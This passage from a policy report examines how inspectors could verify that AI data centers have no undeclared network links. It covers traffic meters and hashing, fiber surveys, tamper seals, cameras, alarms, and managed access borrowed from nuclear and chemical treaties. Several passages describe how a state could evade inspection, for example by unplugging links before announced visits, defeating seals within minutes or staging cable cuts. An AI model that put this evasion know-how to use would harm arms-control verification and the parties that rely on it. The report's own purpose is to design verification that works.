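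Amodo Design has tested the hashing on real hardware at 400 Gb/s. One server sent artificial traffic to another with a 32-core processor, which hashed the packets as they arrived. With packets of 1,500 bytes or more, the server could keep up using either of two fast functions, SipHash and AES-GMAC. BLAKE3 kept up only at 9,000 bytes. At 512 bytes and below, none of the functions kept up.

The small packets matter because chatbot services often send their answers one token at a time. Cankaya and colleagues assume packets of about 200 bytes in their worst case, which is in the range where Amodo's server fell behind, although a real link would rarely be full. SipHash and AES-GMAC also rely on a secret key to prevent someone from creating different data with the same hash. The gateway design requires the prover to recompute the hashes, so the prover would need the key and might then be able to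 create such data. BLAKE3 avoids this problem because it can work without a key, but it was the slowest in these tests.

Amodo also tried a network card with its own processors, which would take up less space than a server. The card's hardware accelerator reached only about 162 Gb/s, because the card had to move every packet in and out of memory. Amodo plans to test field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and thinks some verification plans will need them. It thinks a server for every link is unlikely to be acceptable in plans that cover more than 10,000 links.

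According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo has also built a prototype that limits bandwidth at each server tray, and both Amodo and another developer, Ulyssean, have built prototypes of physical taps. None of this was a test at a working AI site with a prover trying to cheat.

### Estimated costs

Meters at the site's edge should cost little compared with the site itself. In April 2026, Cankaya estimated the cost of metering 60 Tb/s, his high figure for traffic at the edge of a 200,000-chip site. The meters would need about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical modules at $450 each, or about $885,000 in total. That is about 0.01 percent of the roughly $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1, a comparable site. The share would be lower with his ordinary traffic figure.

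Taps inside the cluster cost more because the chips exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world:

| Location | What the tap records | Estimated share of the data center's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Site edge | All traffic | Less than 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Hashes of all traffic | About 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Links between chips | Random samples | About 0.2 to 1.5% |

An appendix to the same estimates gives a slightly higher figure for the storage taps, 0.6 to 0.75 percent. For the links between chips, Cankaya proposes a splitter on every fiber and a switch that connects one randomly chosen fiber at a time to the meter. In his example of a 256-chip unit, the meter would record about 0.01 percent of the traffic.

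These estimates cover only parts, not the physical security needed to stop a prover from running a cable around the tap. The edge estimate assumes inexpensive short-range optics, but taps on the long-distance strands would need receivers that typically cost several times as much.

If an in-line meter fails, the failure could cost the operator more than the meter itself did. By Cankaya's figures, a unit of 256 chips might earn $100,000 a day from customers. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips would earn more than $3 million an hour, so the operator would probably insist on backup meters.

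### How the gateway depends on fiber inspection

A verifier can use the gateway to confirm that the prover's declarations account for all the traffic that crossed it. To conclude that they account for all the traffic that left the site, the verifier also has to know that no outbound traffic bypassed the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues leave that assumption to physical monitoring.

Fiber inspection would provide part of that assurance. If the register of openings is complete and inspectors have accounted for every strand, they have evidence that no fiber bypassed the gateway at the time of their visit. They would need other methods to rule out radio transmitters, signals sent over power lines and storage drives carried out by hand.

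The gateway may also miss training links, since these can bypass the equipment that handles customers' requests. Slides from the network equipment company 1Finity (2026) describe links for training across sites as an extension of the network between the chips, unlike older links between data centers, which were mainly used for backup and moving workloads. The verifier would have to tap such a link separately, or the agreement would have to ban it.

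Fingerprinting a permitted training link would require a lot of storage. In the trillion-parameter example, conventional training sends 2 TB every 10 seconds in each direction, or about 6,300 petabytes (PB) a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips would have to keep at most about 1,260 PB of customer output a year, on drives costing about €22.5 million. At the same price per drive, storing a year of training traffic in one direction would cost about €113 million. If the sites exchanged data only every 100 steps, the traffic would fall to about 63 PB a year in each direction.

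### Rate or content

The choice between a rate meter and a content tap depends on what the agreement allows on each link:

| | Rate meter | Content fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| What it can establish | The most data that could have crossed | Whether the declared data are what crossed |
| What it can't establish | What the data were for | What the data were, unless the prover supplies them later |
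| Encrypted traffic | Works without the keys | Needs the keys for later checks |
| What the verifier learns | How busy the link is, and when | Hashes and their times, plus the results of later checks |

A rate meter is enough if the agreement closes a link or holds it to a very low rate. On a busy link to customers, no workable rate limit stops slow joint training, and only checking the content is likely to reveal it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore makes network taps the default way to collect evidence and uses isolated machines to evaluate it.

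The prover gives up little by accepting a rate meter. The readings might reveal busy hours, outages or the launch of a new service, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that the readings could leak some information about the models at the site. Hourly averages would reveal less than readings taken every second, but they would also give the verifier less detail.

Hashes reveal almost nothing if each one covers enough data. If a hash covered a single token, the verifier could calculate the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and use them to identify the token. Cankaya and colleagues suggest hashing 100 packets together, which makes such guessing impractical. The later checks require more of the prover, which has to bring customers' conversations and a copy of its model into a facility that the verifier also trusts, and keep the encryption keys for any traffic that was still encrypted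 when it crossed the tap.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a hash mismatch could mean evasion, but could also come from a memory error or a fault in the checking software. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, false alarms could destroy the agreement, but if it accepts every excuse, the prover can pass off evasion as an equipment fault. The two sides would need to run the system together before its results count, to learn how often honest traffic fails the check.

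## Keeping the findings valid between visits

The register of openings, the strand count and the equipment list describe a site on the day of the inspection. They can be out of date soon after the inspectors leave, because a technician can plug in a cord or swap an optical module in less than a minute. The verifier can return often, leave behind seals and instruments that record changes, or both. Nuclear inspectors and the US agencies that protect secret cables have long used such methods, but we are inferring that they would also work at the fiber entrances of AI sites.

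### How often inspectors would have to return

Suppose inspectors arrive without warning at random times, making λ visits a year on average. An undeclared link stays in place for *T* years, and each visit has a chance *d* of finding it. The expected number of visits that find the link is then λ*Td*. If the visits are independent of one another and of what the prover does, the chance that at least one finds it is

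*P* = 1 − exp(−λ*Td*)

If a link stays in place for three months (*T* = 0.25) and any visit during that time would find it (*d* = 1), four visits a year have a 63 percent chance of finding it (1 − exp(−1)). Twelve visits a year raise the chance to 95 percent (1 − exp(−3)).

| Time in place | Chance per visit (*d*) | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 | 7% | 21% |
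| One month | 1 | 28% | 63% |
| Three months | 1 | 63% | 95% |
| Three months | 0.5 | 39% | 78% |
| Six months | 1 | 86% | 99.8% |

The fourth row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that each visit has an independent chance of finding a link. If inspectors always found half of all possible links and never found the other half, such as metal-free cables in unknown ducts, twelve visits a year would catch only 48 percent of three-month links.

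Monthly visits have a precedent in IAEA guidelines, which call for inspectors to verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Daily Herald. But monthly visits would take a large staff. Covering just 100 AI sites would require 1,200 visits a year, more than a third of the 3,136 verifications the IAEA carried out in the field in 2023.

Announced visits work well against links that the prover can't remove, but most of the links that matter here are easy to remove. Monthly visits on a fixed date would be certain to find a perfectly visible link that stayed in place for three months, whereas random visits at the same average rate would miss it 5 percent of the time. For a removable link, suppose inspectors come four times a year, give a week's notice and stay for three days. The prover can unplug the link for those ten days and reconnect it afterward. It loses 40 days a year, or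 11 percent of the link's working time, and the inspectors find nothing however carefully they look. Training methods that exchange data infrequently can tolerate such breaks.

Shorter notice leaves less time to hide things. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019* counts 149 visits that year under rules that can give inspectors entry within 24 hours, or sometimes two. Two hours is enough time to pull out cords, but probably not to drag several hundred feet of cable out of a duct and put everything back. Short notice should therefore help more at the manholes than at the patch panels. The prover may learn of an unannounced visit from visa applications or flight bookings, unless the inspectors already live nearby.

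Even a completely unannounced visit is unlikely to catch a link that is connected only briefly. If a technician plugs it in for 15 minutes a day, the chance that a visit falls in that time is about 1 percent. With *d* = 0.01, twelve visits a year would have only a 3 percent chance of catching the link over three months. To do better, inspectors need something that records the connection while they are away.

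### What to seal

A seal is meant to show that someone has opened the thing it was attached to, but it doesn't keep anyone out. The 2011 edition of the IAEA's equipment catalogue, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, describes a sealing system as an enclosure, a means of attachment such as a wire, and the seal itself. Inspectors have to examine all three, because an intact seal on a manhole cover means little if someone has broken through the manhole's wall.

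Some fiber equipment would need an enclosure before inspectors could seal it. An unused port on an open patch panel, for instance, has nothing to run a seal's wire through.

| Object | What someone could do there | What the seal would hold shut |
|---|---|---|
| Manhole cover | Pull in a cable or open a splice case | The cover's lock or lifting points |
| Empty duct | Pull in a cable | The plug at each end |
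| Splice case | Join a spare strand to another cable | The clamp or bolts around the case |
| Unused panel ports | Plug in a cord | A hinged cover on the front and back |
| Empty equipment slot | Insert a transponder | A blank plate over the slot |
| Traffic meter | Bypass or alter the meter | The housing and the fiber connectors |

Operators open working panels often, and a seal that someone has to break every week is a nuisance to both operators and inspectors. It would be easier to move the dark and spare strands to a separate cabinet that nobody needs to open in normal operation, and seal its door.

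A campus with 6 manholes, 20 empty ducts, 10 splice cases, 12 panel cabinets, 4 equipment shelves and 8 meters would still need 80 seals, counting two for each duct. The IAEA verified 26,000 seals in 2023, or about eight for every verification in the field. At two minutes each, reading 80 seals would take one inspector 2 hours and 40 minutes, not counting the time to open wet manholes.

### How the seals work

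The oldest type of seal is a coin-sized metal cap that the IAEA has used since the 1960s. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* explains that the inspector runs a wire around the item, threads it into the metal base and snaps on the cap, which has unique marks inside. To check the seal, the inspector examines the wire and enclosure, cuts the wire and takes the seal to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the marks with pictures taken before it was installed. The seal is cheap and needs no power, but nobody knows the result until staff in Vienna check it, and the inspector has to leave a new seal in its place.

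A newer design, the field verifiable passive seal, removes that delay because inspectors can check it on the spot. It is made of aluminum and polycarbonate and has a pattern etched into its surface. The inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching the seal and uses a special reader to compare them with new ones on the next visit. Wagman reported in October 2022 that the agency had made the seal for pilot use and planned to expand its use from 2023 and eventually replace the metal cap with it.

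Fiber-loop seals use a bundle of plastic fibers instead of a wire. When an inspector closes the IAEA's COBRA seal, it cuts some of the fibers at random. Light shone into the loop then produces a pattern of bright and dark dots, which the inspector photographs and compares with the original image. The IAEA deploys about 2,000 of these a year, usually with metal caps so that one type backs up the other.

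An electronic seal can also record when someone opened it. The IAEA's electronic optical sealing system sends a pulse of light around a glass fiber loop about eight times a second. If the light doesn't return, the seal stores the date, time and duration of the opening. Opening the seal's housing erases the secret keys it uses to sign and encrypt its records. The batteries last two years, and the agency can read the seal remotely. The loop can be more than 1,000 meters long, so one loop could pass through a whole row of cabinet doors, although it would not show which one had opened. If inspectors need to know which, they could give each door its own seal and connect up to 32 seals in a chain.

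Other seals rely on a random arrangement of particles that is very hard to copy. The body of the latest COBRA seal contains reflective metal flakes that settle into a different pattern in each seal during molding. A bolt for underwater nuclear containers holds randomly placed metal discs, which the inspector reads with ultrasound. Part of the bolt breaks if someone removes it. According to the IAEA's catalogue, such bolts can last for decades, so a similar one might suit a flooded manhole. Adhesive seals would be unsuitable there because the agency uses them only for jobs of 24 hours or less.

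The IAEA relies heavily on all of these. In 2021 it verified 27,900 seals, including more than 17,000 passive ones.

### Tests of seals at Los Alamos

Seals have done poorly in published tests. Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and later at Argonne, that tried to defeat seals, which means opening them without leaving any sign that an ordinary inspection would notice. An early Los Alamos study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covered 79 types, and the team found a quick, simple way to defeat every one.

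*Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports results for 244 seal designs, 46 of them in use for nuclear safeguards. The team defeated all 244, in an average of 1.4 minutes and a median of 43 seconds. Half the successful attacks took 12 minutes or less to devise, although learning to carry them out smoothly often took much longer. Each extra dollar spent on a seal delayed the attacker by an average of only 0.3 seconds. Electronic seals did little better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors tended to believe the electronic reader even when the seal showed obvious damage.

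These results are about twenty years old and don't cover the IAEA's new field verifiable seal. The agency also has an independent body assess every seal it authorizes. But an agreement on AI sites would give the attacker some advantages that Johnston's team did not have. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, point out that in treaty monitoring, unlike ordinary security, the suspected cheater is a state with enormous resources that owns the building, and the inspectors are absent most of the time. Sometimes the host's own staff attach and remove the seals while inspectors watch, and few seal designs account for a dishonest installer.

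Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, nevertheless thinks that better seals and better ways of using them could change this. In the 2006 results, about 60 percent of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures and another 30 percent had more complicated ones, which leaves about 10 percent with no good countermeasure. Most of the remedies were changes in how people install and check seals. For example, inspectors could carry a genuine seal for comparison, which they rarely do. Johnston and colleagues also suggest letting inspectors choose which seals to use and keep the used parts for examination.

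Johnston's team also proposes "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret number and erase it as soon as someone opens them. Ordinary seals have to preserve a sign of tampering until the inspector returns, which gives an intruder time to hide it. An anti-evidence seal that shows the right number is intact, and an intruder who replaces it doesn't know what number to put in the copy. The chance of guessing a four-byte number is about 1 in 4.3 billion. Inspectors have to report the number, which also proves that they checked the seal. The team built one working prototype from less than $8 worth of parts, but a prototype from its designers is weaker evidence than a seal that has survived years of hostile testing.

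### Seals beside cameras and guards

An imperfect seal can still be useful if the prover has to defeat several. Suppose a hidden link requires someone to open a manhole, a duct plug and a panel cabinet, and inspectors have only a 20 percent chance of recognizing each defeated seal. If the detections are independent, inspectors have about a 49 percent chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.8³). A prover that opens the cabinet every day risks detection each time. But the prover can practice on copies of the seals in private, so the detections are unlikely to be independent if all three seals are of the same type. Inspectors should mix the types, as the IAEA does with its metal caps and COBRA seals.

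Cankaya, whose traffic gateway depends on physical protection, also regards seals and cameras as helpful layers. He doubts that any device will soon give full assurance against a highly capable opponent without surveillance of the equipment, and he isn't sure one ever will. He suggests monitoring the equipment with cameras, sensors or even vetted guards from diverse backgrounds.

Cameras should cover every panel and equipment rack in the meet-me room, and the lighting should be good enough to show which cabinet a person opens. The IAEA operates more than 1,400 cameras, and its current model has a tamper-indicating housing, long-lasting batteries and three layers of cryptographic protection. The cryptography lets the agency detect false or altered images even if they travel over the host's network.

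A camera that takes a picture every five minutes has about a 14 percent chance of capturing an action that lasts 43 seconds. The IAEA's current camera can take one picture a second, which would capture that action about 43 times but produce more than 31 million pictures a year. The agency's software makes these easier to review by marking pictures in which the scene changes. The camera can also respond to signals from seals and other sensors, so it could take a picture every few minutes while the room is quiet and one a second after a door opens.

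A camera image of a technician at a declared panel doesn't show whether the work is legitimate. Reviewers would have to compare the image with the site's work orders, and a hand or a bundle of cords may hide the port. The camera also can't record what is inside ducts or behind the racks, and many operators would object to having one in the room.

### Monitoring strands and ducts

An OTDR, the instrument that measures a strand by its echoes, can be permanently connected to test the dark strands in turn. Inspectors record a trace of each strand during the survey, and software compares every later trace with it. A different length, a break, a sharp bend or a new joint with enough loss would set off an alarm. If each test takes 30 seconds, one instrument needs two hours to test 240 strands, so a prover could briefly exchange data over a strand between its tests.

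Joining the dark strands end to end would shorten the gap. If technicians spliced them into groups of 12, so that light traveled out on one strand and back on the next, the instrument would have only 20 paths to test and would finish in ten minutes. Splicing would also leave fewer loose ends that anyone could plug in. This works only if the inspectors have access to both ends, and the operator would have to cut a group apart to use a spare strand in an emergency.

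A related instrument uses a strand as a long microphone. It sends rapid pulses into the glass and compares the pattern of scattered light from one pulse to the next. Vibration stretches the glass slightly and changes the pattern at that spot. Commercial systems typically cover 25 miles or more and locate a disturbance to within about 30 feet. They can detect digging, footsteps and the lifting of a manhole cover. Most other monitors protect openings that inspectors already know about, but a vibration sensor buried around the whole fence could also detect crews digging a trench for a new opening. Deep drilling under the fence might be harder to distinguish from background noise.

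*Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015), a document from the US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) often called CNSSI 7003, has detailed rules that could be borrowed for alarmed conduits. It covers cables that carry unencrypted secrets through less secure areas, and it emphasizes detecting intruders over keeping them out. Crews must normally bury outdoor conduit at least 1 meter deep, and every manhole on the route needs a special lock or an alarm.

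Where daily inspection of a conduit isn't practical, the rules require an alarm that detects any attempt to break into it. Motion or infrared sensors can be used instead if they cover all the space around the conduit. The signal must reach an office staffed day and night that can call guards who will arrive within 15 minutes. The alarm must also report its own faults. Staff test each section monthly if the cable carries Confidential information, weekly for Secret and daily for Top Secret. STIG Viewer's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (2026), a current defense checklist, lists a sensor that measures air pressure inside the conduit as an acceptable type of alarm.

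A pressure sensor could monitor an empty duct. A crew would plug both ends and pump in air, and the pressure would drop if anyone removed a plug or drilled through the wall. The software would have to allow for weather, since warming the air by 10°C raises its absolute pressure by about 3 percent.

Visible conduits get random inspections instead, as many as four a day for the most sensitive cables. If the times are completely random, the visit formula applies here too. At four inspections a day, a six-hour intrusion has a 63 percent chance of overlapping with at least one, the same chance that a three-month link has with four visits a year.

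Under an agreement, the guards who respond to an alarm would be the prover's employees, and the prover could block the signal. Johnston and colleagues suggest a method they call the Town Crier, in which the sensor regularly sends a short coded message that all is well and stops when it detects an intrusion. Blocking the message then has the same effect as setting off the alarm. The verifier would still need someone nearby to check the site when the messages stop, which is another reason to have resident inspectors at the largest sites.

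### How often the alarms would be false

Johnston lists frequent false alarms among the typical problems of intrusion detectors, along with cost and complexity. CNSSI 7003 sets no limit on false alarms, and there appear to be no published false-alarm rates for AI data centers. The causes of false alarms below are typical of each type of equipment.

| Monitor | What it detects | Common false alarms | What it misses |
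|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | People and changes in the room | Routine work, changes in lighting | Anything hidden from view |
| OTDR on dark strands | Breaks, bends, changes in length | Crews moving cables, dirty connectors | Very good splices, short uses between tests |
| Vibration sensor | Digging, footsteps, opened manholes | Traffic, storms, cooling machinery | Quiet work at a known panel |
| Pressurized duct | An opened plug or a hole | Temperature changes, slow leaks | Cables in other ducts |
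| Electronic seal | Each opening of the loop | Accidental damage, flat batteries | Holes elsewhere in the enclosure |

Even a low false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a site has 40 monitored sections and each gives one false alarm a month, or 480 a year in total. If the prover tampers once that year and the alarm works, only one alarm in 481 is real, and a reviewer who has dismissed hundreds may well dismiss that one. If reviewers can use camera pictures to explain 95 percent of the false alarms, about 24 remain, or two a month, which inspectors could investigate properly. The false-alarm rate will vary with the soil, the nearest road and the sensitivity settings, so the two sides would have to measure it at each site before deciding how to respond to alarms.

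### Who may break a seal after a cable cut

Sooner or later an excavator will cut a declared cable, and the repair crew can't wait for inspectors to arrive. The agreement should let the operator break certain seals in an emergency if it notifies the verifier immediately, photographs each seal first and keeps all the pieces. When the repair is finished, the operator can attach a temporary electronic seal. The IAEA already lets facility staff attach its electronic seals, provided that inspectors verify them before anyone removes them. For planned work, the operator can give notice so that an inspector can come and break the seal.

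The repair also needs a written record. CNSSI 7003 requires a log of every inspection with the date, time, and inspector's name and title, and the owner must keep this log for at least a year. The standard also requires new certification after any modification. A fiber repair log should add the seal numbers, the strands the crew touched, the position of each new splice, the length of any new cable, and OTDR traces taken after the repair.

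Inspectors can check much of this log against physical evidence. Crews usually repair a cut by inserting a short piece of new cable, which adds two splices to every strand, or 576 splices in a 288-strand cable. If the new piece adds 30 meters to the route, every strand should be about 30 meters longer, and the change should begin at the same distance on each. A strand that now runs far past its old end may have a new destination. Inspectors can also compare the log with the electronic seal's record. If the seal recorded the manhole as open from 3:05 to 9:40 in the morning, but the log records the crew leaving at 7:30, the operator needs to explain why the manhole stayed open for more than two hours after that.

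A prover could cut its own cable as an excuse to open a manhole. Inspectors could compare its repairs with the carrier's outage reports, and an agreement could allow an extra visit after every emergency opening. These measures would not prevent a staged cut, but the prover would have to expect inspectors soon after it.

### From a query to a finding

A broken seal will often have an innocent cause. If each of 80 seals has a 1 percent chance of accidental damage in a year, there is a 55 percent chance that at least one will be damaged. Inspectors should therefore begin by telling the prover what they found, such as "seal 41 on manhole 2 is missing," and asking for an explanation and any records within a few days. Meanwhile, the prover should leave the manhole and its contents alone, apart from emergency repairs.

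If the answer matches the work orders, pictures and seal records, the inspectors replace the seal and close the query. Otherwise they survey the manhole again and retest its strands. They should refer the discrepancy to a joint body of the two sides only if these checks don't resolve it. The joint body could order a wider search or a short-notice visit, and it, not the inspectors on site, would decide whether to make a formal finding. It should treat a missing seal as a gap in the evidence, not as proof of an undeclared link.

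CNSSI 7003 has a stricter rule, under which the owner of a covered cable should normally stop using it after tampering until someone has assessed the incident. A similar rule for inter-site links would give the prover a strong reason to answer quickly, but a false alarm could stop an expensive training run. The agreement could limit the rule to cases where at least two kinds of evidence point to tampering, such as a broken seal and a changed OTDR trace.

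After a gap in monitoring, inspectors learn less from repeating the survey than they would at a nuclear site. Uranium stolen from a container with a broken seal will still be missing when inspectors measure the contents again. But if someone uses a spare strand for a month of joint training and then unplugs it, the new count will match the old one and the strand will show no sign of use. The verifier would have to look for other evidence, such as router records, chip activity or testimony from the technicians.

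All these methods also require the prover to keep letting inspectors in. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), analyzing an IAEA report from June 2026, says the IAEA lost nearly all monitoring of Iran's nuclear sites after Iran suspended access almost a year earlier. Seals left at such a site may still be intact, but inspectors can't check them. An agreement on AI sites should therefore set a deadline for restoring access and treat a longer refusal as a violation, even without evidence of a hidden link.

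## Security limits on access

A prover that keeps inspectors out may be hiding a link, but it may also have honest reasons. The verifier could be a rival state, and the site might hold the prover's most valuable software. To justify restricting access, the prover would argue that inspectors may be spies, that their instruments may copy or plant something, that a map of the fiber would help a saboteur, and that the cabling shows how the cluster works and who uses it.

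### What inspectors could learn, take or leave behind

Governments have refused or obstructed inspections before because they feared espionage. According to Baker, the Soviet Union rejected inspections in the talks that led to the SALT agreements of 1972, the first US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles. According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared that foreign powers would use information about his security services to attack his regime. He had some grounds for this fear, since the Washington Post reported in March 1999 that US intelligence had rigged the inspectors' equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications without the UN's knowledge.

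Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about AI sites. They think an inspector who uses only human senses is very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive, because the inspector would see the building's layout, its hardware and the connections between them. This is true of models, which an inspector can't learn by looking at cables. But the layout and connections are useful to an attacker, and a trained intelligence officer would also notice the locks, the guards' routine and which technicians complain about their pay.

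Inspectors' instruments add to the risk. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists wiretaps, direct physical access and planted portable devices among the ways to attack an AI developer. The clip-on detector that inspectors would use to find live strands draws light out of the fiber, much as a simple wiretap does. The prover can't tell from the outside whether someone has put a faster receiver in the case.

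A handheld device could not record much. One 400 Gb/s channel carries 50 GB per second, so a minute of traffic would fill 3 TB of storage. If the prover encrypts the link, the recording would also be useless without the keys. A small device left in a splice tray is a more serious threat because it could work for months. Permanent meters raise the same concern. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a fairly continuous flow of verification data opens new routes for attack. They suggest that engineers from rival states build the equipment together, or publish the designs and pay anyone who finds a flaw.

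The map is harder to defend, because producing it is the purpose of the entrance survey. The register of openings would show a saboteur which ducts to cut to isolate the site. Crews can usually repair a cut within a day or so, but someone with the full register could cut every route at once and then do it again. Carriers and city permit offices already hold parts of this information. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection doesn't reduce the prover's security if a rival's intelligence services already know everything it would reveal. That condition is only partly met for ducts, since a satellite can photograph the building but can't show which of its 20 ducts holds the live cable. Still, states have accepted similar risks. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

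How much inspectors could learn from the cabling depends on the room. At the fiber entry point and in the meet-me room, they would see how many strands leave the site, which carriers serve it and perhaps customers' names on labels. In a server hall, they could count the cables at each rack and follow them to the switches, which would show them much of the cluster's network design.

| Check | Where inspectors must go | What the prover exposes |
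|---|---|---|
| Manholes, ducts, outside of the walls | Grounds | Routes and entrances |
| Strand count and splice cases | Entrance room | Cable sizes and spare capacity |
| Patch panels and light tests | Meet-me room | Carriers, and names on labels |
| Line terminals, spectrum, rate meters | Meet-me or network room | Equipment models, busy hours |
| Long-distance modules in routers | Wherever the routers are, possibly a server hall | Part of the internal network |
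| Far ends of "internal" strands | Server halls | Rack and switch layout |
| Inside of the walls, floor and roof | Server halls and plant rooms | Layout, power and cooling |
| Content fingerprints | Equipment on the unencrypted side of the link | Hashes, then models and data in later checks |

Inspectors can therefore do most checks on declared fiber in the meet-me room. They have to enter the halls to search for undeclared fiber, because a cable could come up through the floor behind any rack. Instruments can replace some of these visits. If an OTDR in the meet-me room shows that an "internal" strand ends after 200 meters, the strand doesn't reach another city by itself. It could still connect to equipment that sends the data on through a second cable, so inspectors would need to see the far end or be confident that no other cable leaves the hall.

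### What the SL5 draft would allow

The draft Security Level 5 (SL5) standard by Thiergart and colleagues shows what a very cautious owner might demand. SL5 is meant to stop attacks comparable to what 1,000 experts could mount over years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft is version 0.1, dated March 2026, and its drafters expect to change it substantially.

The draft requires any system with a network path to protected models or secrets to be in a Red Zone. Besides the continuous barrier and radio shielding, a Red Zone needs intrusion sensors at every entry point, motion sensors inside and a pair of interlocking doors at each entrance. It may have windows only where safety codes require them. Areas with no network path to protected information are Black Zones, and one building can contain both. Systems that use the protected models directly go in Weight Enclaves, more isolated areas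 inside the Red Zones.

Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one level lower, must be escorted continuously by top-level staff, and everything they do must be logged. The draft doesn't ban foreigners, and it leaves the screening of non-US citizens as an open question. An owner could therefore admit a foreign inspector as an escorted visitor. Testing all 864 strands of the cable in the earlier example would take about 29 hours, which would occupy two cleared employees for a combined 58 hours.

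The rules on connections would help inspectors. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit any link between the protected network and outside networks. Each encrypted link to another compliant facility must pass through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. Weight Enclaves may not have direct network links with each other, and their traffic must travel in protected conduit when it leaves a Red Zone, even if encrypted. A compliant site would therefore have few network exits from its protected area, each with documented equipment, and the owner's security staff would also want to find any fiber that bypassed the encryptors. Inspectors would still have to account for ordinary internet fiber serving a Black Zone in the same building.

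Other owners may also reduce their outside connections. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary of draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, reports that the agency sometimes recommends physically isolating training data from outside networks.

Security rules conflict with inspection most sharply over equipment. The SL5 draft bans cameras, microphones and all wireless devices in Red Zones, so inspectors could not photograph a panel there or leave a camera to watch it. They also could not bring in an OTDR with built-in Wi-Fi. A traffic meter could measure the data rate from the outer side of the encryptors, but a tap that handles readable data would have to go on the inner side, within the Red Zone. Inspectors who opened a protected conduit to count its cables would set off the intrusion alarm.

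Builders could avoid some of these conflicts by putting the entrance room and patch panels just outside the Red Zone, with the encryptors just inside its wall. Inspectors could then count, test and photograph the outgoing strands without entering the Red Zone. The draft's definitions leave it unclear whether the entrance room could be a Black Zone, because its cables lead through the encryptors to protected systems.

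The verifier couldn't rely on the owner's certificate instead, because under the draft the company's own security officer approves the site. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance even for the owner's purposes.

### How earlier treaties managed access

Under managed access, an inspected state that hides something from inspectors must find another way to answer their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has some of the most detailed rules. Any member can request a "challenge" inspection of another member it suspects of a violation, and the request can cover any facility, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reserves these inspections for specially designated members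 of the regular inspection staff.

Part X of the convention's Verification Annex allows the inspected state to remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment and log off computers. The state may also use random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter. The same method can apply to rooms and their contents. In exceptional cases, the state may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. It must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered or closed has nothing to do with the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

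These rules also give the inspected state up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site's perimeter, which is ample time to pull a cable out of a duct. The inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site before then. The inspection itself may last up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a determined cheat, because by 2021 no state had requested a challenge inspection.

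The IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives nuclear inspectors wider access, covers the same problem in Article 7. A state can ask for managed access to prevent the spread of information useful for making nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. It can tell the agency in advance where managed access may apply. The arrangements must still let the agency do the work needed to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

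Access to a location the state hasn't declared is more limited. Baker explains that inspectors there first take environmental samples, and may make visual observations and use other instruments only if the samples don't settle the question. A state that can't provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighboring location or by other means.

In practice, access can take far longer than the protocol's 24 hours' notice suggests. In January 2020, the IAEA asked to visit two sites in Iran, and Iran agreed only in August. The samples were still useful because uranium particles are hard to remove completely. Baker reports that inspectors found processed uranium at all three sites they suspected. After a seven-month delay at a data center, inspectors would have much less to find, because a disconnected cord leaves no residue.

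The US–Soviet treaties instead limited inspections by object size. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles of intermediate range, each side stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. They could examine departing vehicles and containers big enough to hold a banned missile, but could not walk through the factory. This automatically protected most of the plant's secrets. A fiber agreement can't copy the rule, because any size limit small enough to catch a glass strand would also catch harmless objects.

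Even this narrow right caused disputes. In March 1990, after an argument over how to operate the X-ray machine, the Soviet plant at Votkinsk sent out missiles before American inspectors could scan their containers. The later New START treaty had no such monitoring, reportedly because it had been expensive and not very useful (Baker).

For short-notice visits to other INF sites, the inspected side had to stop moving missiles within an hour of learning the inspectors' choice of site, and had to get the inspectors there within nine hours. A fiber agreement could similarly forbid anyone to touch cords or splice cases after notice of a visit. Satellites could help check that missiles had not moved, but only seals and cameras could show that nobody had pulled out a cord.

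The 1991 START treaty let inspectors count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. The covers were not supposed to interfere with the count, but in 2005 the US State Department complained that some Russian covers did.

### Applying managed access to fiber

Nobody appears to have tried managed access at a data center's fiber entrance, so the measures here are inferred from the treaties and telecom practice. Each measure protects some of the prover's secrets but also makes some kind of cheating easier.

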